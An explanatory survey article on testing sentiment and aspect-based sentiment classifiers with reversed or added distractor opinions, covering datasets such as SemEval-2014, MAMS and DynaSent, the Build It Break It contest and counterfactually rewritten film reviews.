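# Testing sentiment classifiers with added or reversed distractor opinions

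## Sentiment classifiers and how a correct answer can come from the wrong words

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion expressed in a text, such as a restaurant review, usually as positive, negative or neutral. The label gives the opinion's polarity, or direction. Companies run these programs on reviews, survey answers and social media posts.

Researchers can test a sentiment classifier by reversing an opinion in the text or adding a new one, then checking whether the answer changes when it should and otherwise stays the same. These tests measure how much the classifier's answers depend on distractor cues, which are words or clauses that carry sentiment but should not decide the answer.

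### Overall sentiment and sentiment towards a target

Early classifiers gave one answer per text. In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney averaged the orientation of a review's phrases containing adjectives or adverbs, and counted the review as a recommendation if the average was positive. Accuracy on 410 reviews averaged 74%, with 84% for cars and 66% for films.

A single sentiment label describes a review poorly when the customer hated one dish and loved another. Aspect-based sentiment analysis instead classifies each opinion separately. An aspect is something the review expresses an opinion about, such as the food or the service. The target is the aspect whose polarity the classifier must predict, and every other aspect in the text is a non-target aspect. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* (Liskowski and Jankowski, 2026) formally defines the task as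 predicting a polarity (positive, negative or neutral) for each aspect *a*ᵢ in a set {*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ}, given a text *t*.

Most work on this task uses restaurant and laptop reviews from a 2014 research competition, described in *SemEval-2014 Task 4* (Pontiki, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2014). *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries* (Xing, Jin and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 63 papers from leading conferences and found that 50 used these reviews. The competition had four labels, and SemEval's *Task Description* gives examples of each. "I loved their fajitas" is positive, and "The fajitas are their first plate" is neutral. "The fajitas were great to taste, but not to see" is a conflict, because it gives opposing opinions of the same thing. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the fajitas are negative and the salads are positive. Later studies often drop the conflict label.

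The gold label is the answer counted as correct. For the 2014 reviews, a graduate student and an expert linguist chose the labels, and a third expert helped where they disagreed. Some cases were still unclear, such as "12.44 seconds boot time", an example from Pontiki and colleagues that could be praise, a complaint or a plain fact. Neutral is still the least reliable label, and Liskowski and Jankowski found that annotators often confuse it with mild praise or mild criticism. Tests that turn a clear positive into a clear negative mostly avoid this problem.

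Researchers then measure accuracy, the share of labels the classifier gets right, on a held-out test set of labelled texts not used in training. Accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. Of the 1,134 labelled aspects in the restaurant test set, 728 are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 64%. The best model that Liskowski and Jankowski trained on the 2014 data alone scores 91.8% on restaurants and 87.2% on laptops.

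An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sentence one word at a time, updating a list of numbers after each word, and the final list determines the label. A plain LSTM receives no information about the target. *Effective LSTMs for Target-Dependent Sentiment Classification* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example "The picture quality is amazing but the battery life is too short". A plain LSTM produces the same final numbers whether the target is picture quality or battery life, so it has to give both the same label. On Twitter posts, giving the LSTM information about the target raised accuracy from 66.5% to 71.5%.

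BERT is first trained on much more text. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in books and Wikipedia articles and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on labelled examples of a particular task. For aspect-based sentiment, the input is typically the sentence and the name of the target. A prompted model is a large language model that does the task from written instructions, with few or no labelled examples. In the comparison by Liskowski and Jankowski, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 87.9% on restaurants and 83.4% on laptops.

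### Counting words

Take a sentence from Xing and colleagues: "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries." The target is the burgers, and the gold label is positive.

A very crude classifier might add one for each positive word in the sentence and subtract one for each negative word. A total above zero means positive, below zero negative, and zero neutral. Here "tasty" and "crispy" make +2, so the answer is positive, which is correct. But nothing in the rule ties "tasty" to the burgers. Changing "crispy" to "soggy" lowers the total to zero and makes the answer neutral, although the burgers are still tasty.

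In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list words that signal a good or a bad film review, then counted those words to classify 1,400 reviews, half of them positive. The students' lists were 58% and 64% accurate, against 50% for guessing. A list of 14 items that the researchers drew up after looking at the data, including the question mark and exclamation mark, was 69% accurate. A positive word is a surface cue, meaning that it often occurs with the right label but doesn't determine it.

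The original burger sentence cannot distinguish the counting rule from a competent classifier, because both answer "positive". The same is true of any sentence whose opinions all agree, provided the rule recognises the words. Any number of such sentences would show only that the classifier can tell praise from complaint, not whether it can tell praise for the burgers from praise for the fries.

According to Xing and colleagues, sentences of this kind make up about four fifths of the 2014 test instances. A classifier that cannot see the target could in principle get all of them right. It would also get some of the rest right. For example, if it answers "positive" for both the picture quality and the battery life of the camera, it is still right about one of them. So a classifier could reach a respectable accuracy while ignoring the target.

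Training may lead a neural network to do something similar to counting words, even though nobody programs it to. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, argue that datasets often have systematic gaps that allow a simple decision rule to do well. If the training reviews rarely contain opposing opinions, ignoring the target causes few extra errors in training. Testing on held-out reviews then doesn't reveal the fault, because held-out data often contain the same biases as the training data, as Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Accuracy*. For comparison, Xing and colleagues trained a BERT classifier without giving it the target. A supposedly target-aware model that behaves like this one on the edited sentences is probably ignoring the target too.

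### Three edits and the correct response to each

Editing a sentence so that its opinions conflict solves this problem. The table shows the three basic edits, with example sentences from Xing and colleagues, who produce such edits automatically. The last column shows the result of applying the counting rule.

| Edit | Sentence (target: burgers) | Correct response | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
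| None | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries. | Positive | +2, positive: right |
| Reverse a non-target opinion | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries. | Keep the answer: positive | 0, neutral: wrong |
| Reverse the target opinion | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries. | Change the answer: negative | 0, neutral: wrong |
| Add an opposing clause | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | Keep the answer: positive | +1, positive: right |

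Each edited sentence forms a minimal pair with the original, meaning the two differ by a small edit made to test one thing. Ribeiro and colleagues call this an invariance test when the answer must stay the same, and a directional expectation test when the answer must move in a known direction.

The test needs both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. A program that always answers "positive" gets three of the four rows right and fails only on the reversed target. A program that switches to "negative" after any edit would pass on the reversed target but fail on the other two edits.

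The bottom row shows that a classifier can pass because the distractor is too weak. The counting rule passes here because one complaint does not outweigh two compliments, but a second complaint would bring the total to zero and a third would make it negative. Gardner and colleagues make the general point that such tests have only negative predictive power. A failure shows that the classifier's behaviour departs from the task, but a pass cannot confirm that the two match, because no test set covers every nearby sentence.

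Reversing the opinion on the target can also turn an unchanged opinion into a distractor. In the original sentence, "crispy" pointed to the right answer, but once the burgers are terrible, it points to the wrong one. A wrong answer to "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" therefore has at least two possible causes. The classifier may have missed the new opinion on the burgers, or it may have given too much weight to the fries. Testing "Terrible burgers" alone would help to separate these causes. If the classifier gets the short sentence right and the long one wrong, the fries are the more likely cause.

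The edits also rely on the aspects being distinct. One sentence in the 2014 restaurant data praises a friendly waiter but regrets the lack of a supportive staff. Pontiki and colleagues label the waiter positive, the staff negative, and the broader category of service as a conflict. Reversing the opinion on the staff would therefore change the label for service, though not the label for the waiter. Similarly, a complaint about soggy fries is a distractor when the target is the burgers, but not when the target is the food, since that includes the fries.

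### When the question concerns the whole text

For overall sentiment, there is no non-target aspect to ignore. Every opinion in the review may count towards the verdict, so an added complaint may rightly change the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues allow for this in a test that adds phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets addressed to airlines and requires that the predicted sentiment not become more positive. The test doesn't require an exact label, so a classifier passes if it ignores the added phrase or becomes more negative.

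Human labels are least dependable for mixed texts, which is a problem for tests that require an exact label. *Sentiment analysis is not solved!* (2019) examines 836 sentences that four classifiers all got wrong. Of these, 185 express mixed polarity, such as "The plot was nice, but a little slow". The original gold label was neutral for 45% of the mixed sentences and leaned positive or negative for the rest. For 34 of the 185, the annotator who rechecked them judged the original label completely wrong. If a researcher adds a complaint to a positive review, keeps the label "positive" and marks the classifier wrong for answering "neutral", the mistake may well be in the label.

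The edit is a clean test only when the gold label of the new text is established independently of the old label. The wording can sometimes establish it. "Some people think you are excellent, but I think you are nasty", another test sentence from Ribeiro and colleagues, is negative because the writer says which opinion is their own. For unedited reviews, the reviewer's star rating can provide the label. Pang and colleagues relied on such ratings, and they describe a common type of film review in which the reviewer lists a great plot and a good cast, then says the film fails anyway. Most of the sentiment words in these reviews are positive but the verdict is negative, so they contain distractors without any editing. A rating applies only to the text the reviewer wrote, so if someone adds a paragraph, new readers need to judge the result.

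### Fixed test sets and searched attacks

Researchers write the edits above, or generate them by rule, before testing any classifier on them. Because the test set is fixed, people can read every item and check its label, and researchers can test every classifier on the same items.

An attack, by contrast, is a search for an edit that achieves a goal, usually a changed answer. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a software toolkit for such experiments, divides an attack into four parts: the goal, constraints on which edits are acceptable, a way of producing candidate edits, and a search method that repeatedly queries the model and keeps the most promising candidates. In one example, a BERT classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence. After the search swaps "perfect" for "spotless", it rates the sentence as negative with 100% confidence.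 This is a real fault, but it is little evidence of how often the classifier goes wrong on ordinary text, and the same swap might not change another model's answer.

The literature confusingly calls both approaches "adversarial". Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compared them on a related task, answering questions about a paragraph. They added a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it, and human checkers removed any addition that was ungrammatical or contradicted the right answer. Four models had an average F1 score (a measure of word overlap with the correct answer) of 75.7 on the original paragraphs. The average fell to about 43 with one approved sentence picked at random, and to 31.3 when the procedure tried each approved sentence on the model and kept the most damaging one. A longer search that could combine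 words without regard to grammar lowered the average to 6.7.

Adding a randomly chosen approved sentence accounts for about 32 of the 44 points lost. Using the most damaging sentence instead lowered the models' scores by another 12 or so, and some of that extra loss may have had nothing to do with distraction. Jia and Liang gave the same material to people, who scored 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 89.2 with the random sentence and 79.5 in the worst case of up to five sentences. They attributed much of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, because people who answer several versions of each question are likely to get at least one wrong, and the procedure keeps the worst answer.

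## Evidence from naturally occurring reviews with mixed opinions

Many customers write sentences with mixed opinions, such as praise for the burgers and a complaint about the fries. These sentences can test a classifier much as edited ones do, without the risk that an edit has made the label wrong, because annotators labelled what the customer wrote. However, it is hard to find enough of these sentences and to work out why a classifier gets them wrong.

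### Conflicting opinions in the 2014 reviews

Xing and colleagues counted conflicting opinions in the 2014 laptop and restaurant test sets. Each instance pairs one sentence with one target, so a sentence with three aspects supplies three instances. In 83.9% of laptop instances and 79.6% of restaurant instances, the target has the same polarity as every other aspect. Only 59 of the 638 laptop instances and 122 of the 1,120 restaurant instances provide the cleanest natural test, in which the target's polarity differs from that of every other aspect.

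The best classifier in the comparison was a BERT network trained on extra product and restaurant reviews before fine-tuning. Its accuracy on laptop reviews was 78.53% across all instances but 59.32% on the 59 with mixed opinions. On restaurant reviews, its accuracy was 86.70% across all instances and 63.93% on the 122 with mixed opinions.

Accuracies measured on such small subsets are imprecise. The laptop accuracy of 59.32% means 35 correct answers out of 59, so a single answer changes it by 1.7 percentage points. The standard error of a proportion *p* measured on *n* instances is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 6.4 points for the laptop subset and 4.3 for the restaurant subset. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 47% to 72% for laptops and from 55% to 72% for restaurants.

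The drop is probably not due to chance. On the instances outside the subsets, the same classifier got 80.5% right for laptops and 89.5% for restaurants. The gap is therefore 21 points on laptops (95% interval roughly 8 to 34) and 26 points on restaurants (17 to 34). The size of the gap is uncertain, and the laptop subset is not useful for ranking two classifiers a few points apart. The intervals are also rough, because they treat the instances as independent when two targets often come from the same sentence.

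In *A Failure of Aspect Sentiment Classifiers and an Adaptive Re-weighting Solution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) found conflicting opinions in 38 laptop test sentences (9.2% of those with a labelled aspect) and 80 restaurant test sentences (13.3%). Two annotators, whose main complaint was how long the work took, then searched other laptop reviews for more examples and brought the laptop total to 78.

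On these sentences, a BERT classifier with extra training on reviews scored 51.1% for laptops and 65.5% for restaurants, compared with 76.9% and 84.2% on the full test sets. Four older neural networks did worse, scoring 42% to 50% on the laptop sentences and 43% to 57% on the restaurant ones. The figures are averages over ten training runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training but not the effect of which sentences the annotators happened to find.

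Xu and colleagues also deleted the target from the trained BERT classifier's input at test time. Accuracy fell from 76.9% to 76.0% on the full laptop test set and from 84.2% to 80.0% on the restaurant set. Such small drops are to be expected when most test sentences contain no conflicting opinions.

### Other reasons for the drop

Besides the conflict itself, the biggest measurable difference between conflicting sentences and the rest is in their labels. Of all the restaurant test instances, 65% are positive, but in the conflicting sentences only 37% are (85 of 228). The accuracy of a program that always answers "positive" would therefore fall from 65% to 37%, a bigger drop than BERT's, even though distractors cannot affect its answers. On laptops, the same program's accuracy would fall from 53% to 35%.

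Neutral targets are also more common in the conflicting sentences, where they make up 36% of the restaurant instances, compared with 18% in the full test set. Annotators are least consistent on the neutral label, so some of the extra errors may have little to do with the other aspect. Xu and colleagues suspected that conflicts involving a neutral aspect are also harder because the writer gives an opinion of one thing and only mentions the other, so there may be no "but" to mark the change.

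Macro F1 gives some idea of how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the mix of labels. A label's F1 score combines the share of the classifier's uses of that label that are right with the share of the label's true cases that it finds. Macro F1 averages these scores across all labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. BERT's macro F1 falls by 9 points on the restaurant sentences, from 76.2 to 66.9, while its accuracy falls by 19. On the laptop sentences, its macro F1 falls by 24 points, nearly as much as its accuracy. This suggests that a good part of the restaurant drop comes from the mix of labels, although macro F1 still depends somewhat on that mix. The laptop drop is harder to interpret because about half of the conflicting sentences came from a different collection of reviews.

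Mixed sentences will also tend to be longer because they contain two opinions, and the extra length gives more chances for an unfamiliar word or an awkward construction. Some express the second opinion indirectly, as in one of Xu and colleagues' examples, "The screen is great and I can live with the keyboard's slightly smaller size".

The failures therefore happen on sentences that customers wrote. But comparing mixed sentences with other sentences cannot show how many of the errors the distractor caused. Measuring that requires minimal pairs in which only the non-target opinion changes.

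### MAMS: a dataset of mixed sentences

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) addressed the shortage of examples in *A Challenge Dataset and Effective Models for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* by building the Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment dataset (MAMS), in which every sentence has at least two aspects with different polarities. They took reviews from the same New York restaurant collection as the 2014 restaurant sentences, split them into sentences and dropped any longer than 70 words. Three experienced language-processing researchers marked the aspects and labelled the polarity of each. The team then deleted every sentence that had only one aspect or whose aspects all had the same polarity.

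This left 13,854 instances, with an average of 2.62 aspects per sentence. The test set has 1,336 instances, so the 95% interval around a score of 82% is about 2 points either way.

A classifier that is not given the target produces one answer per sentence, so on MAMS it cannot classify every aspect of a sentence correctly. The table compares accuracy on MAMS and the 2014 restaurant reviews. TextCNN is a network that detects informative short phrases, TD-LSTM is the target-aware LSTM of Tang and colleagues, and MemNet uses the target to weight each word in the sentence.

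| Classifier | Sees the target | 2014 restaurants | MAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCNN | No | 75.9% | 52.7% |
| LSTM | No | 75.6% | 52.5% |
| TD-LSTM | Yes | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| MemNet | Yes | 81.0% | 64.6% |
| BERT | Yes | 84.5% | 82.2% |

The two LSTM rows are the most informative. Giving the LSTM the target changes its score by less than a tenth of a point on the 2014 reviews but raises it by 22 points on MAMS. Someone with only the 2014 figures might reasonably conclude that the target information was useless.

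The ranking of the classifiers also changes. MemNet scores 5 points higher than TD-LSTM on the 2014 reviews but 10 points lower on MAMS. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to MemNet largely discarding word order. It can find the opinion words in a sentence but has trouble identifying which of them apply to the target.

Of the 1,336 test instances in MAMS, 607 are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 45%, and the target-blind networks score only 7 points higher. Many of the conflicting labels therefore come from an opinion about one target and a mere mention of another. Such a sentence might test whether a classifier wrongly applies praise for the food to a waiter about whom the customer expressed no opinion. This is a fair test of distraction, but it differs from a test that pairs praise with a complaint.

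Jiang and colleagues trained each classifier on MAMS before testing it there, so BERT's small drop reflects what it can learn from thousands of mixed sentences. This does not mean that BERT handles mixed sentences well in general. The BERT classifier in the Xu study, which was trained on ordinary reviews, did much worse on conflicting sentences.

Scores on MAMS have risen only a little since. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2020) took second place in a 2020 competition on the dataset with a network that classifies all the aspects of a sentence together, described in *Transformer-based Multi-Aspect Modeling for Multi-Aspect Multi-Sentiment Analysis*. HyperAI's public leaderboard, *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis On Mams*, lists 86.1% for a later model, YORO. That is 4 points above the BERT score in the table, but Xing and colleagues got 84.5% from their own BERT classifier on MAMS, so much of the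 apparent progress could come from differences in training.

The evidence for large language models is less clear. Liskowski and Jankowski included MAMS in a mixture of synthetic reviews and 17 public datasets. GPT-4o scored 82.2% on the whole mixture and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83.7%, but these scores don't show how either model did on the sentences with mixed opinions alone.

### Sentences that four classifiers all got wrong

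Many classifiers still give one answer per sentence, and the evidence on how they handle naturally occurring text comes from studying their errors. For *Sentiment analysis is not solved!*, Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal trained four classifiers on each of six English datasets, which covered news, social media and reviews of hotels, films and products. Three were neural networks, including BERT, and the fourth was a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a sentence but ignores their order. The researchers collected the 1,113 test sentences that all four got wrong and annotated them for 18 phenomena, such as sarcasm, idioms and unusual spelling. They then removed 277 with incorrect gold labels, leaving 836 in the published dataset.

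The counts seem to include the removed sentences. Mixed polarity is the second most common label, with 185 sentences, or about one in six, after no sentiment, with 214. Negation applies to 97. There is no category for contrast, but nearly a third of the mixed sentences (about 60) contain a "but" clause. The counts overlap because a sentence can have several labels.

The figure for mixed polarity is probably too low for ordinary text, because the researchers removed sentences containing both positive and negative sentiment from the news dataset and discarded posts that scored high on both from one of the social media datasets. However, we can't calculate an error rate from the 185 errors, because nobody annotated the mixed sentences that the classifiers got right.

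For negation, the researchers did compare sentences that the classifiers got right with sentences they got wrong. The negation did not apply to the opinion in 80% of the correctly classified sentences, compared with only 25% of the misclassified ones. They concluded that classifiers learn to ignore most negation, which works well unless the negation applies to the opinion. The errors therefore came mostly from missing a negation that should have changed the answer, rather than from being distracted by an irrelevant one. This separate weakness matters for any test that reverses an opinion by inserting "not".

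Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal also compared two versions of BERT on these hard sentences. One was trained on 8,544 whole sentences from film reviews, and the other on about 155,000 labelled phrases from the same reviews. Training on phrases raised accuracy on negation from 23.9% to 38.6%, but on mixed polarity only from 21.2% to 26.5%. Even these gains overstate the benefit of the phrases, because the first version's errors had been used to select the hard sentences. It was therefore certain to score zero on those from its own film dataset, where almost any other classifier would have done better.

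### DynaSent and the meaning of "neutral"

Potts, Wu and colleagues (2020) looked for sentences that a good classifier would get wrong. Their dataset, *DynaSent*, has 121,634 sentences collected in two rounds, with one label per sentence.

The first round used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, fine-tuned on existing sentiment datasets, to classify sentences from Yelp reviews. For half of the sampled sentences, the classifier appeared to be wrong because it had predicted "positive" for a sentence from a one-star review or "negative" for one from a five-star review. An angry review can contain a sincere compliment, so the stars could not serve as labels for individual sentences. Instead, five crowdworkers labeled each sentence as positive, negative, no sentiment or mixed. For example, the classifier predicted "negative" for "I was very mistaken, it was much more!", but four of the five workers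 chose positive.

For the second round, the researchers trained a new classifier with the first round's sentences included and had crowdworkers try to fool it. Each worker started from a real Yelp sentence and could edit it, so this round is only partly natural text. About 19% of the attempts succeeded. In a pilot, workers had written sentences from scratch, and many reported other people's praise and then contradicted it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". The researchers used the pilot sentences only as training data.

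Mixing praise with complaint was another common strategy. Most workers labeled 18% of the sentences in the second round's training data "mixed", compared with 4% in the first round's. This strategy doesn't affect the scores, though, because the test sets exclude every sentence that most workers called mixed. Test sentences can still contain distractor cues, but only if at least four of the five workers agreed on a single label.

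Later models have done well on what remains. In *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, Beno (2025) tested several of them, including ELECTRA, another relative of BERT. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First RoBERTa classifier (2020) | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Second RoBERTa classifier (2020) | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| ELECTRA Large, fine-tuned | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted without examples | 81.0 | 80.1 |
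| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 89.7 | 87.0 |
| People (estimate) | 88.0 | 90.0 |

Potts and colleagues chose the test sentences so that the classifier they were trying to fool would do no better than guessing, which is why two of the scores are 33.3. The first classifier, though weaker, beats the second on Round 2 because they did not select those sentences to fool it. The human estimate is deliberately cautious, since nearly half of the workers never disagreed with the gold label. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scores slightly above that estimate on Round 1 and 3 points below it on Round 2. Beno had to tell the prompted models not to answer "mixed".

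Potts and colleagues' first classifier had an F1 of 84 or more for positive and negative film-review sentences, but only 43.5 for neutral ones. They suspected that the neutral labels were the problem. Datasets often fill the neutral category with three-star reviews or middling ratings, and a reader may give a middling rating to a sentence that expresses no sentiment, one that expresses two opposite sentiments, or one whose meaning is unclear.

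To check, they had crowdworkers relabel about 1,100 of the film-review sentences with the same four options. Of the 229 sentences originally labeled neutral, the workers labeled only 44 as having no sentiment and 39 as mixed, and they could not reach a majority on 25. They labeled the largest group, 121 sentences, as plainly positive or negative. So some "neutral" sentences do have mixed sentiment, though in this sample more of them expressed a mild opinion that the original labels had missed.

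Of the 108 relabelled mixed sentences, 39 were originally labelled neutral, 34 positive and 35 negative. Training on such labels does not teach a classifier a consistent way to handle mixed sentences.

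## Evidence from test sentences written or edited by people

Ordinary reviews contain few minimal pairs, because customers seldom write the same sentence twice with one opinion changed. People can create such pairs by changing a few words in a real sentence and deciding the correct label for the new version. The main studies of this kind date from 2017 to 2020. Newer models have replaced the classifiers tested in these studies, so the scores are outdated, but researchers still use the designs.

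### The Build It Break It contest

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest called Build It Break It, in which some teams built sentiment classifiers and others, called breakers, tried to fool them. The training data were 6,921 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The breakers looked at the classifiers' answers to one batch of new sentences, then edited sentences from a second batch of about 500. Each test pair had an original sentence and an edited version. The edit could reverse the sentiment or leave it unchanged, and the breaker supplied the label.

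A pair "broke" a classifier if the classifier got exactly one of the two sentences right. If it got both wrong, the pair didn't count, because nobody could tell whether the edit had made a difference. The organisers tested six classifiers, all older than BERT. Two used words and short phrases but ignored their position in the sentence, and the other four were neural networks.

*Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017) describes 99 pairs made with four kinds of edit. Some edits changed the grammar or the form of a word, such as "convincing" to "unconvincing". Semantic edits often changed small words, turning "too dumb to make the grade" into "just dumb enough to make the grade". Pragmatic edits, such as sarcasm, depended on what a reader would infer, and they broke the classifiers most often. Edits that required knowledge of the world, such as replacing "light as a feather" with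 "light as a brick", broke them least often.

Several of the edits are close to a distractor test because they keep the praise but change what it applies to or whose opinion it is.

| Original (positive) | Edited version (negative) | Classifiers wrong on the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| "The performances are uniformly superb" | "The marketing was uniformly superb" | 6 of 6 |
| "An inspiring story for teens and up" | "An inspiring story for racists" | 6 of 6 |
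| "An exceptional science fiction film" | Many people have told the writer so, "but I simply can't see why" | 5 of 6 |

The marketing sentence is the closest to the burgers and fries example. It still contains "superb", but the word no longer describes anything relevant to the verdict on the film. A classifier that answers "positive" may have based its answer on the irrelevant compliment, or it may have failed to infer that a critic who praises only the marketing disliked the film. These causes cannot be distinguished from the pair alone.

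The six classifiers broke on an average of 72.6% of the 99 pairs. In 87 of the pairs the edit reversed the sentiment, so a program that always answered "positive" would get exactly one sentence right in each of those and break on 88% of the set. Random guessing between the two labels would break on 50%. The classifiers did worse than guessing by this measure because they usually kept the same answer when the edit reversed the sentiment.

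The other 12 pairs kept the sentiment the same, so they tested whether a classifier would change its answer without good reason. None of them broke more than half of the classifiers. Mahler and colleagues suspect that their edits left enough of the original wording for keyword detection to succeed. One edit turned "one of the worst movies of the year" into "not one of the worst movies of the year", which they still labelled negative. The 72.6% therefore mostly measures missed changes in sentiment, and is weak evidence of how often a distractor makes a correct answer wrong.

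In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews*, the winning team, Staliūnaitė and Bonfil (2017), also used conflicting opinions. They labelled "It's harmless, sure, but it's also charmless" negative, then added "not" before both adjectives and changed the label to positive. Many of the classifiers had trouble with both versions. In another pair, the original called a film flawed and contrived. The team put those words in quotation marks and added "What do they know", and every classifier missed the change.

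Some of the recorded errors are probably defensible answers. Staliūnaitė and Bonfil chose labels partly by asking whether they would watch the film after reading the comment, and warned that other people might judge differently. Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable and recommended that outside readers check disputed ones in future contests.

### Handmade and automated edits

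Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *BIBI System Description*, tried to automate the breaker's work. They trained a program, by trial and error, to find the words whose removal most damaged the predictions of their own convolutional network. They then replaced those words with synonyms or antonyms and checked the effect on the network. Some of the resulting sentences were odd, such as "I don't like this lovely movie", so people removed the garbled and ambiguous ones and corrected minor grammatical mistakes. The final set contained 42 pairs, drawn from 521 sentences.

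A fourth team, from the company VTeX, generated new sentences with a neural network and picked out about 100 by hand. The contest's published tables divide the number of broken pairs by the number of sentences, which halves every percentage. Dividing by the number of pairs, as Mahler and colleagues do, gives these break rates:

| Breaker team | Method | Pairs | Average break rate | Range over six classifiers |
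|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staliūnaitė and Bonfil | By hand | About 50 | 74% | 67–80% |
| Mahler and colleagues | By hand | 99 | 73% | 69–79% |
| Li and colleagues | Search, then human checks | 42 | 51% | 40–79% |
| VTeX | Neural generator, then human selection | About 100 | 18% | 13–23% |

The break rate depended much more on who made the edits than on which classifier was tested. On each of the two handmade sets, the six classifiers' break rates fall within about 13 points of each other, while the team averages range from 18% to 74%. So a break rate doesn't measure how often a classifier errs on real reviews. The breakers chose sentences and edits they expected to work, and nobody knows how often similar sentences appear in real reviews. Partly for this reason, Mahler and colleagues ran no significance tests. They also could not check whether their sentences sounded natural.

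The automated pairs are also biased, because much of what the search found was specific to the network that Li and colleagues used in it. The pairs broke that network 79% of the time, but the other five classifiers only 46% of the time on average.

### Film reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews from IMDb so that each review's verdict was reversed. The workers had to keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes, but they were not asked to fool a classifier. Each rewrite took roughly five minutes in the pilot studies. Two workers edited each review, the researchers inspected all the results and rejected about 2%, and one accepted version of each review went into the dataset. This gave 2,440 pairs, of which 488 formed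 the test set.

The workers reversed opinions in several ways without deleting them. Some added a qualifier, changing a world that "is fantastic" to one that "is supposed to be fantastic". Others put quotation marks around a compliment or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. A rewritten review also keeps most of the original's plot summary and incidental remarks, so a classifier that has learned to associate those with a sentiment will tend to predict the original label.

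The table shows accuracy on the original and rewritten test reviews for three of the five kinds of classifier in the study. The linear classifier gives each word a fixed weight, and the LSTM reads each review in both directions.

| Training reviews | Linear: original / rewritten | LSTM: original / rewritten | BERT: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
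| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 rewritten | 87.8 / 76.2 | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

The linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews falls to chance accuracy on the rewritten ones, and the LSTM does little better. BERT loses only 5 points, perhaps because it had already learned from much other text. Training on more original reviews raises BERT's score on both test sets but barely changes the gap between them.

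All of these edits reverse the verdict, so the test cannot catch a classifier that overreacts to any small change.

### What training on the rewritten reviews achieved

In the original reviews, "horror" tends to appear in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones. Workers who reverse a review's verdict have no reason to change the film's genre, so "horror" appears in both the negative and the positive version. Training on both versions cancels the association, and Kaushik and colleagues found that the linear classifier stopped giving such words much weight.

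The fairest comparison is between models trained on 3,400 original reviews and models trained on a mixture of 1,700 original and 1,700 rewritten reviews, because the amount of training data is the same. With the mixture, BERT's accuracy rises from 86.1% to 95.1% on rewritten reviews and falls from 90.2% to 88.5% on original reviews. The LSTM's accuracy on rewritten reviews rises by 32 percentage points.

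Part of this gain may come from learning how the workers write. A linear classifier trained and tested on rewritten reviews scores 91.2%, compared with 80.0% for one trained and tested on the same number of originals, so the rewritten reviews must contain more predictable wording. Workers who made a review positive most often inserted words such as "great", "good" and "best". A BERT classifier trained to tell rewritten reviews from originals was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

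Results on other kinds of text are harder to explain in this way, since the crowdworkers did not write or edit that text. With the same amount of training data, the mixture raised BERT's accuracy from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts, and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 comparisons across the five kinds of classifier and three sources of text.

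*Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels* (2019) argues that a second set of real reviews is generally a more informative test than rewritten reviews, which differ from anything a customer would write. This is sensible if the aim is to predict accuracy on a new website. However, two sets of real reviews differ in many ways at once, so they do not provide the controlled comparison that a review and its rewritten version do.

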